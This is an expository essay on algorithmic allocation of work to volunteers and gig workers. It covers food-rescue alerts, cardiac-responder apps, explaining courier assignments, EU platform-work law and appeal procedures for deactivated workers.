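| Share of trips claimed | Nearby volunteers | Volunteers chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| Downtown | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Outer suburbs | 45.7% | 68.8% |

The overall gain is barely statistically significant, and the downtown difference could easily be chance. The suburban gain narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, but it is large, and it makes sense that distance is a poor guide where few people live nearby. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, the refereed account of the project, also reports a significant improvement in claims.

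Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, blame alert algorithms for widening the gap between districts, although in the 2022 trial the gap was widest under the old distance rule. They propose giving each area its own alert budget while keeping the average number of alerts fixed. Suppose 80 per cent of trips start in the centre, where people have a 10 per cent chance of accepting, and 20 per cent in the suburbs, where the chance is 3 per cent.

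| | Alerts per trip, centre | Alerts per trip, suburbs | Centre trips claimed | Suburban trips claimed | All trips claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 30 | 30 | 96% | 60% | 89% |
| Unequal budgets | 25 | 50 | 93% | 78% | 90% |

The suburbs gain a lot and the centre loses little, because the last few alerts in the centre achieved almost nothing. But the suburbs have fewer people to alert, with Tang and colleagues counting 720 volunteers near downtown trips and only 85 near trips in the worst-served region. Those 85 would tire first, so a larger alert budget for an area also needs a limit on alerts per person.

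Nobody knows what that limit should be. One charity allows one alert a week and the other allows six a day. Shi, Zhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting and Presenting Task Difficulty for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* that none of the earlier alert algorithms comes with verified evidence of how it handles volunteers leaving. Until someone tests this, it is sensible to let each volunteer choose a limit.

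### Standing commitments

Most food donations recur every week, so a charity can avoid sending alerts by asking somebody to take the same trip each week. Food Rescue U.S. lets volunteers "adopt" a recurring trip or claim a single one. *Commitment on Volunteer Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Lo, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) analysed nearly two years of its records, covering 1,652 volunteers. About two thirds of sign-ups came from adopted trips, although only 30 per cent of volunteers had ever adopted one.

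Adoption prevents missed collections. These waste food, and a donor whose food nobody collected was also 3.4 times as likely to stop offering that donation for at least six weeks. But volunteers with a fixed trip have less reason to open the app, so they may not notice a new donation. Places with more adoption also tended to have more missed trips, although this doesn't prove that adoption caused them.

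Lo and colleagues modeled this trade-off mathematically and found that, looking one week ahead, a charity should either let volunteers adopt every trip or not allow adoption at all. Adopted trips offer certainty, while one-off trips keep volunteers looking at the app. The more volunteers and trips there are in the one-off pool, the easier it is to match them. Letting volunteers adopt only some trips shrinks that pool without covering all the other trips. In one of their simulations, this mixed policy made the platform decline. Which extreme is better depends on whether volunteers with adopted trips stay more engaged than the others.

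I would be wary of banning adoption because of this model, which treats volunteers as nearly interchangeable. A ban would hurt a charity whose regulars like their Thursday run. The finding is more useful as a reason to check whether new donations go unclaimed where most volunteers have fixed trips.

A volunteer can refuse a one-off alert by ignoring it, but once she has adopted a weekly trip, the app counts her as coming unless she says otherwise. She needs an easy way to do that. A reminder two days before, with a "skip this week" button, would give the charity time to find someone else and let her keep the trip the following week.

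### Letting volunteers help write the rule

The dispatcher chooses the recipient before any volunteer sees a trip, and that choice determines how far the volunteer has to drive. In *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 study with 412 Food Rescue, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let donors, recipients, volunteers and staff help design an algorithm for choosing recipients. Each participant built a computer model of their own views, for example on how to weigh distance against need. When a donation arrives, the models vote on their owners' behalf.

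For example, four models could vote by ranking three shelters. A shelter would get two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Model of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | Near shelter | Poor shelter | Large shelter |
| A donor | Near shelter | Poor shelter | Large shelter |
| A recipient | Poor shelter | Large shelter | Near shelter |
| A staff member | Poor shelter | Near shelter | Large shelter |

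The poor shelter beats the near shelter by six points to five because no model ranks it last. The volunteer's model was outvoted this time, but it will count again in the next vote.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs and considered the process fairer. The study doesn't show that volunteers then accepted more trips. It also concerned who receives the food, whereas volunteers might care more about who gets the alerts. The same method could settle who gets them, for instance by asking volunteers to choose between alerting ten regulars and alerting a hundred occasional helpers. Volunteers have no contract or union to help them object to a rule, so a vote on it matters more to them than it might to employees.

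### Volunteers at cardiac arrests

In many places, an app alerts trained volunteers near a suspected cardiac arrest so that they can start resuscitation before the ambulance arrives. The newest detailed figures come from Munich, where volunteers accepted 332 of 2,939 alerts (11.3 per cent) between April and September 2024, according to *Reasons why smartphone-alerted first responders abort missions* (Stein, Braun and colleagues, 2026). About a fifth of the accepted missions ended early.

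In a survey, 130 volunteers gave 213 reasons for turning back. Their reasons suggest that turning back is not a sign of unreliability, though an operator might take it for one.

| Reason for turning back | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Ambulance already there or on its way | 41.8% |
| Too far away | 21.6% |
| Address unclear or impossible to find | 12.2% |
| Not ready to respond | 8.5% |
| No help needed | 7.0% |

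The design of the service caused some of these problems. Volunteers could see certain details only after accepting, and they had no way to ask the dispatch centre a question. A fault also kept them from receiving the dispatchers' extra notes during the study. Only about a quarter of registered users answered the survey, and they may be the keenest. However, the reasons given in Munich resemble those given in Berlin and other German regions.

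People who never accept have ordinary reasons too. *An app to keep* followed users of another responder app for three years. In the third year, 57 of them said they had declined a mission, many of them rightly. The most common reason, given by 32 people, was that the mission was no longer available. Others were at work, minding children or unwell. Six had drunk alcohol, and four were afraid of making a mistake.

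A volunteer who does not respond to an alert may not have decided to refuse. *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders* cites research on PulsePoint, an American app, in which 23 per cent of volunteers responded and 32 per cent of the people the app alerted never received the message, for example because they were away from their phones or had switched them off.

Volunteers who do go may face a difficult scene. *General practice and cardiac arrest community first response in Ireland* reports that a quarter of the patients volunteers reached were already dead, and a further 14 per cent had not had a cardiac arrest. Some of the four Munich interviewees described doubting their own ability, or meeting hostility from relatives and ambulance crews. Stein and colleagues didn't ask how people felt after staying at home, so we can't assume that declining does volunteers no harm.

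### Treating silence as normal

Operators should make it easy for volunteers to pause alerts. 412 Food Rescue lets volunteers block time slots, and Munich's app lets them suspend their availability. Stein and colleagues suspect that many users leave themselves marked as available when they aren't, and recommend weekly schedules. A "quiet until Monday" button on each alert would be easier still. Volunteers shouldn't have to give a reason for using it, and the pause should end automatically so that people don't stop volunteering because they forgot to switch alerts back on.

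The operator shouldn't publish scores. Lo and colleagues cite research in which showing workers how they compared with their coworkers raised their productivity, so a leaderboard might well bring in more trips at first. But unlike a paid worker, a volunteer at the bottom of the list, perhaps because she has a new baby, has no wage to keep her there and can delete the app. Thanking people privately for what they did avoids that risk.

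Alerts should state the facts without reproach. For example, "Forty loaves, pick-up by eight, nobody has claimed this yet" helps a volunteer decide, while "Families will go hungry because nobody responded" blames her for a shortage she didn't cause. If she declines, the app should thank her or send no reply.

The software also shouldn't label people unreliable because they don't respond. It may send someone fewer alerts for trips she never takes, but it should still show her every open trip, because too few opportunities can also drive people away. Lo and colleagues found that volunteers without a fixed trip were less likely to leave when more donations were available. To find out whether people's habits have changed, an operator can also send some alerts at random to those the model would skip, as one arm of the Pittsburgh trial did.

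When many people decline the same trip, the trip itself may be the problem. Shi, Zhi and colleagues explain that a bad first experience, such as a confusing pick-up point, is one reason volunteers leave. They built a model that predicts which trips will be hard, so that beginners can start with easy ones. The model is only moderately accurate, scoring a hard trip as harder than one that isn't about 69 per cent of the time. The volunteers and staff they consulted preferred the design that gave volunteers the most information and the most freedom to choose. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language model that sorts volunteers' comments for 412 Food Rescue's staff. The paper reports that 0.5 per cent of donors were responsible for more than 30 per cent of the problems. Phoning those donors about their loading doors may help the charity more than sending more alerts.

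### When nobody comes

When volunteers are alerted to a cardiac arrest, the risk is no longer wasted bread, because someone may die if nobody responds. *Circumstances and causes of sudden circulatory arrests*, on a text-message system in the Dutch province of Limburg, reports higher survival when at least one volunteer responded. Other differences between places where somebody responds and places where nobody does may explain some of this, but the Irish paper also cites randomised trials in the Netherlands and Sweden in which volunteers increased resuscitation and defibrillation before the ambulance came. Because lives are at stake, an operator might feel entitled to press people harder or to remove those who ignore alerts.

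The stakes justify louder alerts, including at night for people who have agreed to that, but they are not evidence that pressure would work. Munich has about 1.4 registered responders per square kilometre, so a circle with a radius of 600 metres contains one or two on average. At the city's target of ten per square kilometre, it would contain eleven. The city's figures imply that each person accepts with a probability of roughly 6 per cent, if two people get each alert. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the eleven accepts is 49 per cent.

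If reproachful messages raised each person's probability to 8 per cent but led three of the eleven to quit, the chance would still be 49 per cent. If a fourth person quit, it would fall to 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have tested such messages on responders, but they show how a few departures could cancel the gain. Recruiting more people carries no such risk. In *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, at least one volunteer accepted in 91.9 per cent of the 1,877 cardiac arrests.

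The operator can't tell whether a volunteer ignored an alert 200 metres away to watch a film, which is perhaps wrong, or because they were drunk, minding a baby or out of signal range. Pressure to respond would reach all of these volunteers, and might even persuade the drunk one to go. *Characterization of non-cardiac arrest PulsePoint activations in public and private settings* reports that about half of suspected cardiac arrests turn out to be some other emergency, so a missed alert is often less serious than it seems.

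A volunteer who accepts an alert and then can't continue should say so promptly, as with any accepted job. The app should let them do this with a single tap that immediately alerts someone else. It should never wait for one person to confirm before trying the next.

The ambulance service owes the patient a response, and the German apps alert volunteers at the same moment as the ambulance. Food charities usually have no such backup. *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes how they phone a small set of experienced volunteers when a trip stays unclaimed. Dispatchers should rotate these calls, so that the most willing people don't get them all, and keep a paid option in reserve. 412 Food Rescue had 672 unclaimed trips over fourteen months, and sending a courier for each at €15 a trip would have cost about €10,000. A charity that can't afford this should arrange in advance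 for donors to refrigerate the food overnight or for recipients to collect it themselves.

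## Explaining an assignment

A volunteer can guess why an app alerted her about the bakery round the corner, but a courier offered a job on the far side of town usually can't tell why she was chosen, because she sees only her own offer. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery work, describes platforms that hide the wider situation from couriers. Couriers who have to guess the reason for an offer may reject a sensible job because they think it is a mistake.

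People want explanations mostly so that they can act on them. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, hoped explanations would help them spot errors, prepare a challenge and learn what to do differently next time. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

### What there is to explain

An operator may have to explain four things about an assignment, and an answer to one seldom answers the others.

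| What the operator explains | The person's question | When to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The general rules | What does the program consider, and how much does each thing count? | Before the first day of work, before any change, and on request |
| The reasons for one assignment | Why did this job come to me? | In a line on the offer, with more on request |
| What would have changed it | Which fact would have sent the job to somebody else? | On request, and always if something on the person's record tipped the decision |
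| The cost of refusing | What happens to my pay and my next offers if I say no? | On the offer, before the person answers |

In the earlier example, the program offered Ana the curry although she was closer to the pizza. The explanation "We keep total riding time as short as possible" states the general rule correctly, but Ana doesn't know where Ben is, so she can't tell from the rule whether the program made a mistake. The program chose this assignment because giving her the pizza and another courier the curry would have added five minutes of riding.

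The operator can find out what would have changed the decision by running the calculation again with one number altered. Ana was five minutes from the curry. If she had been more than ten minutes away, the program would have offered her the pizza.

An employee needs to know the general rules for assigning shifts before she fills in her preferences, and the reasons for her own shifts when the manager publishes the rota. Reasons written for managers may not help her. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital rota, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift, with a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". That tells a planner why the ward can spare somebody, but it doesn't tell the nurse who loses the shift why she was chosen.

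For a volunteer, one sentence is usually enough: "You're getting this because you live within five miles and haven't blocked Thursday evenings." She can then change the setting if she doesn't want such alerts.

### One offer, explained twice

Suppose Ana's account still lists a motorcycle, although she rides a bicycle. A restaurant is 4.5 kilometres away, and the customer lives 3 kilometres beyond it. The program assumes 30 kilometres an hour for a motorcycle and 15 for a bicycle, so it expects Ana at the restaurant in 9 minutes when she really needs 18. The next courier could be there in 12. The app offers her €6 for a trip of about 15 minutes, not counting any wait at the restaurant, and adds this explanation:

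> You received this offer because our matching system identified you as the best courier for this order, based on many factors, including your location.

The same message would fit any offer to any courier, so Ana learns nothing from it about this one. An adequate explanation might read:

> We offered you this order because we expect you at the restaurant in 9 minutes, and the next courier would need 12. We used your location and the vehicle on your account, a motorcycle. If you were on a bicycle, we would expect you in 18 minutes and offer the order to somebody else. If you decline, your pay and later offers stay the same. If something is wrong, you can correct your vehicle or ask a person.

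| What Ana wants to do | With the empty message | With the adequate message |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the pay | She sees €6 for 15 minutes, or €24 an hour. | She realises that the trip takes 30 minutes by bicycle, so it pays €12 an hour. |
| Find the mistake | She knows only that the restaurant is far away. | She sees the word "motorcycle". |
| Get it corrected | She can complain that her offers are bad. | She can name the wrong entry and change it. |
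| Avoid such offers in future | She can move around town and hope. | She knows that correcting the entry should help. |
| Refuse | She has to guess what it will cost. | She knows that it costs nothing. |

The adequate message is too long to read at a junction with a 15-second timer running. The offer could show "9 min by motorcycle. No penalty for declining" and display the rest when tapped. The full text should stay in the app afterwards, because many people will only wonder about an offer once they have stopped cycling.

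The line about declining has to be true. An operator with a 70 per cent acceptance threshold might have to write, "You have declined six offers today. Declining this one could cost you about €24." Ana needs this line more than any other, though few operators would like sending it.

The reasons given for an assignment have to come from a record of the decision, including the location, vehicle and times the program used, because an explanation somebody writes afterwards can sound plausible and still be wrong.

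An accurate explanation can mislead by mentioning only one of several changes that would each have altered the outcome. The program described earlier adds a delay to the expected times of couriers who often refuse. Ana's expected time was 5.8 minutes and Ben's was 5.7, so Ben got the order although Ana was closer. If Ana asks why, the operator can truthfully reply that she would have got the order had she been ten seconds closer, or had she accepted 66 per cent of past offers instead of 60. Only the second answer reveals that her past refusals counted against her.

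*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives a similar example of a bank that prefers applicants from one demographic group. The bank can tell a rejected applicant that they would have gotten the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have gotten it if they belonged to the favored group. The applicant has no reason to suspect discrimination. Some programs that generate such explanations let the user list which facts the explanations may mention.

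An allocation system needs a rule about what its operator must include when explaining an assignment. If the result would have changed had a past refusal, a rating or another entry on the person's record been different, the explanation should include that entry, even if many other facts would also have changed the result.

### What people assume without an explanation

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), the study that introduced the term "algorithmic management", shows how Uber and Lyft drivers made up for incomplete explanations of their assignments. The companies told drivers that requests went to the closest driver, but ratings and time spent online could also count. The study drew on interviews with 21 drivers in 13 American cities and 12 passengers, as well as 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 company blog posts.

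Drivers sometimes got requests that made no sense to them. One driver knew that three colleagues were waiting near a passenger who was more than ten minutes away. The driver rejected the ride, concluding that the system had made a GPS error. Another drove 17 miles to a pick-up without complaint because few drivers were out and, as the driver put it, "I just really am the closest." On the forums, drivers who asked why the app had sent them across town got sympathy but no answer.

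The researchers inferred that explaining distant requests might persuade more drivers to accept them. That is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it, because the app explained neither of these rides and both drivers relied on their own theories. Uber has also changed its app considerably since then.

Newer interviews suggest that some workers don't know software is involved. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers, mostly in person in the Delhi region and Bengaluru, and 21 others, including platform executives and worker advocates. When asked who decided on orders, pay and incentives, the workers gave answers that included a supervisor, a store manager and "a team in Bangalore". Many thought the app only delivered decisions that people had made.

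Sixteen interviews can't show how many couriers believe that people control their assignments. The belief is partly right, since people choose the program's goals and set the pay rules. But a courier who thinks a supervisor is withholding orders may waste time trying to win them over. The general rules should therefore explain which decisions the software makes, which ones people make and whom she can ask about each.

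One of the Indian workers said workers wouldn't understand the "algorithms" and the "maths" even if companies explained them. Another had never opened the parts of the app that reported his acceptance rate and punctuality. Both are good reasons to put a short explanation, in plain words and minutes, next to the decision instead of in a separate tab.

### Explanations compared with control

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explaining an allocation makes it seem fairer. In a laboratory, 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven used a website to divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each. Each person spread points over the items, an algorithm chose a division, and participants took home their share.

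The participants rated the fairness of the result three times on a seven-point scale. They gave the first rating after seeing only who got what. Before the second, they saw a step-by-step description of the algorithm's rules and a table of everybody's points and items. Before the third, they could change the division, alone and then as a group.

In interviews, participants said the description of the rules didn't by itself make them see the result as fair. The table had a much larger effect, making the result seem fairer to some and less fair to others. Some had felt sorry for a neighbour with unpopular snacks, then learned that he had wanted them. Others had been content with their own share until they saw that somebody else had done much worse.

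Having the chance to change the algorithm's division helped in every group. All the groups considered the division fair afterwards, although only five (22 per cent) changed anything. Seventeen people said that trying alternatives showed them the algorithm's answer might be the best available. Talking also helped, for example when one participant explained that she wanted an item for her flight.

Every group went through the stages in the same order, so the conversation or the passing of time may have caused part of the improvement. Dividing crisps among cooperative strangers also differs from dividing Saturday evening shifts among people who need the money. And a manager can't show everyone's scores to a small team without revealing private preferences.

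Still, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It found that explanations made people feel better informed, while a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Neither strengthened the other's effect. In the nurse scheduling tests, the nurses and planners liked the reasons that came with the software's suggestions, but the reasons didn't make them significantly more likely to accept the advice or more confident in their decisions.

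An operator that wants people to accept assignments should not expect much from explanations alone. Explaining to Lena why she has the Friday evening shift probably helps her less than letting her trade it with Omar. The explanation is still worth giving, because without it she can't tell whether the rota contains a mistake.

### What EU law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, deals mainly with the general rules. A platform that uses software to take or support decisions about people must tell them:

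- that it uses such a system or is introducing one
- which kinds of decision the system takes or supports
- which kinds of data and main parameters it considers, and their relative importance
- how a person's own data or behaviour influences the decisions
- the grounds for closing or restricting an account, refusing payment and similar measures

If the platform monitors people automatically, it must also disclose what it monitors, why, and who receives the data.

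The platform must give each person a concise written version in plain language by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever they ask. People can also request a detailed version. Workers' representatives get the detailed version without asking, before the platform starts using the system. This makes sense because a courier needs to understand her own offers, while a union needs enough detail to compare the treatment of hundreds of couriers.

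Article 9 seems to require a platform to tell people if its ranking learns from refusals, because refusing an offer is behaviour. It doesn't require the platform to show, with each offer, the consequences of refusing it.

The term "relative importance" leaves room for evasion. In the program that adds a delay for likely refusals, 5 minutes of Ana's 5.8-minute score came from distance and 0.8 from her refusals. The operator could truthfully state that refusals make up about a seventh of her score. But the refusals decided who got the order, because distance put Ana 0.5 minutes ahead of Ben and the refusal delay added 0.6 minutes more to her score than to his. A less misleading measure is how often a factor changes the outcome. The operator can rerun last month's orders without the refusal delay and report the share that would have gone to a different courier.

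Article 11 gives people a right to an oral or written explanation of any individual decision that the software took or supported, and to a trained contact person who can discuss the reasons with them. The recitals, which guide the interpretation of the directive, extend this to "the lack of a decision" and to sets of decisions. A courier could ask why she got no offers on Friday night, or why her offers have become worse since March. The recitals also confirm that self-employed people have these rights. The duty to explain sanctions is stricter and requires written reasons. All of this depends on national laws that most member states have yet to pass.

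Ordinary employees have to rely mainly on data protection law, which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

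The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that right, because she couldn't easily understand them. She has to be able to tell which of her data the agency used. The court added that the Austrian judges could find it enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Ana gets this kind of explanation when the app tells her what would happen if she were on a bicycle.

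The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. The argument applies just as well to shifts and deliveries, but the legal right covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. One offer of a €6 delivery probably doesn't qualify, though a ranking that removes most of a courier's income might. The right usually doesn't cover a rota that a manager has properly reviewed.

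Adams-Prassl proposes requiring all employers to disclose their systems. Employers would tell job applicants about them as early as possible and again with a contract offer, then update employees at least once a year. The notice would include the weight of each factor, the name of any outside supplier and instructions for contesting a decision. But Adams-Prassl also warns against overloading people with information.

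### Gaming a disclosed rule

Operators worry that people who know a rule will exploit it, and some drivers in the 2015 interviews did. One had learned that Lyft sent drivers requests from a wider area the longer they waited, and switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Others parked among colleagues' cars so that no requests would reach them, because they wanted a break without losing a guaranteed hourly rate.

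The parked drivers were using a rule that the companies had published, that requests go to the closest driver. Lyft hadn't published its rule about waiting times, but that didn't prevent the trick at the traffic lights. Keeping the rule secret only disadvantaged the drivers who hadn't heard of the trick, who either rejected distant rides and lowered their acceptance rates or took the rides unwillingly.

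Publishing the waiting-time rule would also force the operator to fix it. If the app carried waiting time over any break shorter than ten minutes, drivers would gain nothing by switching it off at a red light. Much of what operators call gaming is self-employed people choosing their work well, and a setting for the maximum pick-up distance would let drivers do this openly rather than by stealth.

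The objection is stronger when the program relies on what people say about themselves. In the earlier example, Priya got all three weekend evenings under the first rota. If she were told truthfully that scoring Friday evening 7 instead of 4 would have spared her that shift, she would know what to write next week. Her colleagues would soon learn to do the same, and the scores would no longer reflect people's real preferences. Operators should still disclose the rule, but they should choose one that still works when people know it, such as giving each person a fixed number of points to divide among the shifts.

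Fraud checks are the only good reason for real secrecy. A worker in the Indian study said that a friend sometimes worked under his account, and that the app's selfie check didn't catch it. An operator needn't publish how it detects shared accounts, but it should tell a person what she is accused of and on what evidence. Another worker in that study got a penalty for not wearing the company T-shirt, even though he had sent a selfie in it, and he could hardly contest the penalty without knowing which photo the company meant.

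### Trade secrets

Companies also argue that their allocation rules are valuable because competitors don't know them. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument to avoid telling the woman more about her assessment. The court ruled that a company which believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. A national law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as a general rule in Austria did. Under the Platform Work Directive's recitals, courts should be able to order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it.

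Most useful explanations don't reveal anything secret. Ana needs to know that the program took into account her vehicle and her distance from the restaurant, and Wolt already publishes both factors. A competitor would learn little from that, and nothing about how Wolt predicts cooking times or bundles orders. An operator can keep its source code and forecasting models confidential, but it must still explain its assignments.

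The same approach protects other couriers' privacy. "The next courier would need 12 minutes" explains the decision without identifying Ben or showing where he is.

The directive's duties apply to an operator even if an outside company runs the system, so an operator buying software should make sure the contract gives it the right to this information before signing.

### Explanations that only reassure

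An explanation can calm people without making them better informed. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming an American state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group got useful explanations, another got explanations that added no information, and a third got none. Everyone then solved ten more cases without help, for a bonus based on accuracy.

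People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given empty ones, and earned more than people given empty explanations or none. The empty explanations were no better than none. Yet participants found the empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, so an operator that surveys its couriers about the "smart matching system" message could easily get good ratings for it.

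More detail doesn't remove the risk. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examines how adding information to an explanation, even an accurate one, can persuade people to trust a model more than they should. In the snack experiment, twelve people blamed a bad result on participants entering the wrong points, although the designers had chosen the formula. Seven found it hard to complain because the table showed they had done well.

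This objection holds up best of the three. A courier who reads every day that she was "the closest available" may stop asking why the nearest job pays so little. Honest wording can't prevent that, because the explanation assumes the rule without justifying it. People also need some way to change the result, and someone other than the operator must be able to question the rule.

Operators can test whether their explanations inform people. They could show a hundred couriers the same twenty past offers, four of which rest on an error such as a wrong vehicle or an outdated location. Only half of the couriers would see the explanations. If both halves find the same number of errors, the operators should rewrite the explanations, even if the couriers liked them.

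## Handling appeals

An explanation can show Ana that her account lists the wrong vehicle, and she can then correct the entry. If the software has already suspended her because of the error, she also has to appeal to get somebody to lift the suspension and repay what she lost.

Most disputes don't need a full appeal. A courier who gets one bad €6 offer needs a way to correct her data, and an employee with an impossible shift needs a swap or a word with the manager. The procedure described here is for sanctions, such as withholding pay or suspending an account, and should also be open to people whose ranking takes away most of their work. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025) explains that a cut in offers may count as deactivation under the city's law if it follows, for instance, several refusals in a row.

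### An appeal from start to finish

Suppose Ana's operator runs a fraud check that compares how long each delivery takes with a forecast. Her account still lists a motorcycle, so the forecast for a typical trip is 15 minutes, but she needs 30 on her bicycle. After nine such trips, the program flags her for delaying orders on purpose and recommends closing her account. This is plausible, since the Seattle guide warns that a company could describe a slow delivery or a roundabout route as fraud.

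The operator should notify Ana before it acts and give its reasons. Kumar and Narayanan list complaints that Indian apps show a one-line "policy violation" banner with no evidence and hide the appeal behind several taps. They propose a "deactivation card" that shows the clause the worker allegedly broke, time-stamped evidence and the effect on her account, with an appeal button on the same screen. Ana's card would list the nine deliveries, the forecast and actual time for each, and the word "motorcycle", without which she could only deny cheating.

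A courier who appeals a deactivation for slow deliveries should normally be allowed to keep working until the operator has decided, because a few more slow deliveries do little harm. Seattle requires 14 days' written notice before deactivation, but a company can deactivate someone immediately for "egregious misconduct", which covers threats to safety, harassment and deliberate economic harm. Some exception is necessary, because if a passenger accuses a driver of assault, the operator has to take him off the road that day, although he may be innocent. But the city reports that most of the deactivations it hears about fall under the exception, so the notice period protects fewer people than it seems to.

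An operator that suspends a driver before reviewing the case could pay the driver's average earnings until it reaches a decision. Drivers who did nothing wrong could then still pay their rent, and the operator would have a reason to decide quickly. It would sometimes pay drivers who did break the rules, which is tolerable if the review takes three days but expensive if it takes three months.

Next, Ana must be able to give her side. She uploads a photo of her bicycle and points to the location record of the nine trips, in which she never rode faster than 22 kilometres an hour. The photo proves little, since anyone can photograph a bicycle, but the location record is strong evidence and the operator already has it. Operators should therefore let suspended workers keep access to their messages, trips and pay records. Seattle puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that the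 worker more likely than not committed the violation. If the company fails to keep the required records or give them to the worker, the law presumes that the company broke the rules unless it can prove otherwise.

The reviewer should be someone who had no part in the original decision, can see the raw data and can reverse the sanction without asking permission. In Ana's case, that person finds the mistake within minutes by comparing her speeds with those of couriers on bicycles and motorcycles.

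Ana also needs a deadline and a proper answer. Two weeks is a reasonable limit for a closed account, and a good operator will usually be much faster. If the limit passes without a decision, the account should reopen automatically, except where somebody's safety is at stake, in which case the operator should start paying. The answer has to deal with what she argued:

> You told us that you ride a bicycle. The location record of the nine trips confirms this, and your times are normal for a bicycle. We have withdrawn the warning and corrected your listed vehicle.

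A notice rejecting an appeal should explain why the worker's evidence didn't change the result and name an outside body that can hear the case next.

If the operator had closed Ana's account first and taken ten days to reopen it, it would owe her money. A drivers' union in Washington State calculates lost pay by dividing a driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation by 84 and multiplying the result by the number of days locked out. If Ana earned €5,040 in those 12 weeks, she averaged €60 a day and should get €600. The operator should also restore her pay tier, because she might have lost it after ten days without deliveries.

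The last step is to correct the system. Other bicycles are probably listed as motorcycles too. The operator can search for accounts whose recorded speeds don't fit the listed vehicle and withdraw any warnings caused by the mismatch, without waiting for those couriers to appeal. It should then make the fraud check compare recorded speeds with the listed vehicle before issuing a warning.

### Disputing the facts and disputing the rule

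Ana's case is easy because a fact was wrong. Suppose instead that she rides a heavy cargo bike, her account records this, and the operator closes the account of anyone who takes 50 per cent longer than the average cyclist. The data are correct and the software applied the rule properly. Researchers who study contestability, the extent to which people can challenge a system's decisions, disagree about how far an appeal should reach in a case like this.

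Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The contributors disagreed about what contestability requires, but they generally saw it as a protection for individuals, similar to existing ways of challenging human decisions. An operator who follows this model would set up something like the procedure above. That procedure suits the motorcycle case well, but it may not help in the cargo bike case, because a reviewer who only checks whether the staff or the software followed the rule will find that they did.

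*Beyond explainability* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2022) focuses on the grounds for challenging a decision. It distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from a justification, which gives reasons why the result is a good one. A justification has to refer to a standard outside the system, such as a law or a principle of fairness. "You took 50 per cent longer than average" explains why Ana's account was closed. To justify closing it, the operator would have to show that slow riding is good evidence of fraud, which it clearly isn't when the rider is on a cargo bike.

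Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) take the widest view in *Contestable AI by Design*, a review of earlier research. They list five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, controls that let people adjust a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to scrutinise the system. They add six practices for the people who build and run it, including testing before and after launch and development methods that bring disagreements into the open. Under this approach, an appeal is only one safeguard among several, and cargo bike couriers would have had a chance to object before the operator introduced the rule.

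An operator with a small budget should build the individual procedure first, because someone who can't work needs an answer this week. It should then have the reviewer apply Henin and Le Métayer's test too, which costs almost nothing. The appeal form can offer two grounds, "you have a fact wrong" and "the rule is unreasonable in my case", and the reviewer must be able to grant an appeal on either. One reviewer can't settle whether the rule should stay in place for everyone else.

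### Reviewers who only confirm the software

Companies accused of firing people by algorithm usually reply that a person was involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this defence on 4 April 2023 in several cases that drivers brought against Uber and its competitor Ola.

Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its risk specialists had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges rejected it because Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the specialists had, or shown that they had any real influence on the outcome. The court concluded that the human role was not much more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to the protections that EU data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions. In the Ola case, the court also treated the company's fraud score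 and earnings profile as automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain them.

The drivers won, but Uber did not properly comply with the order to give two of them information, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

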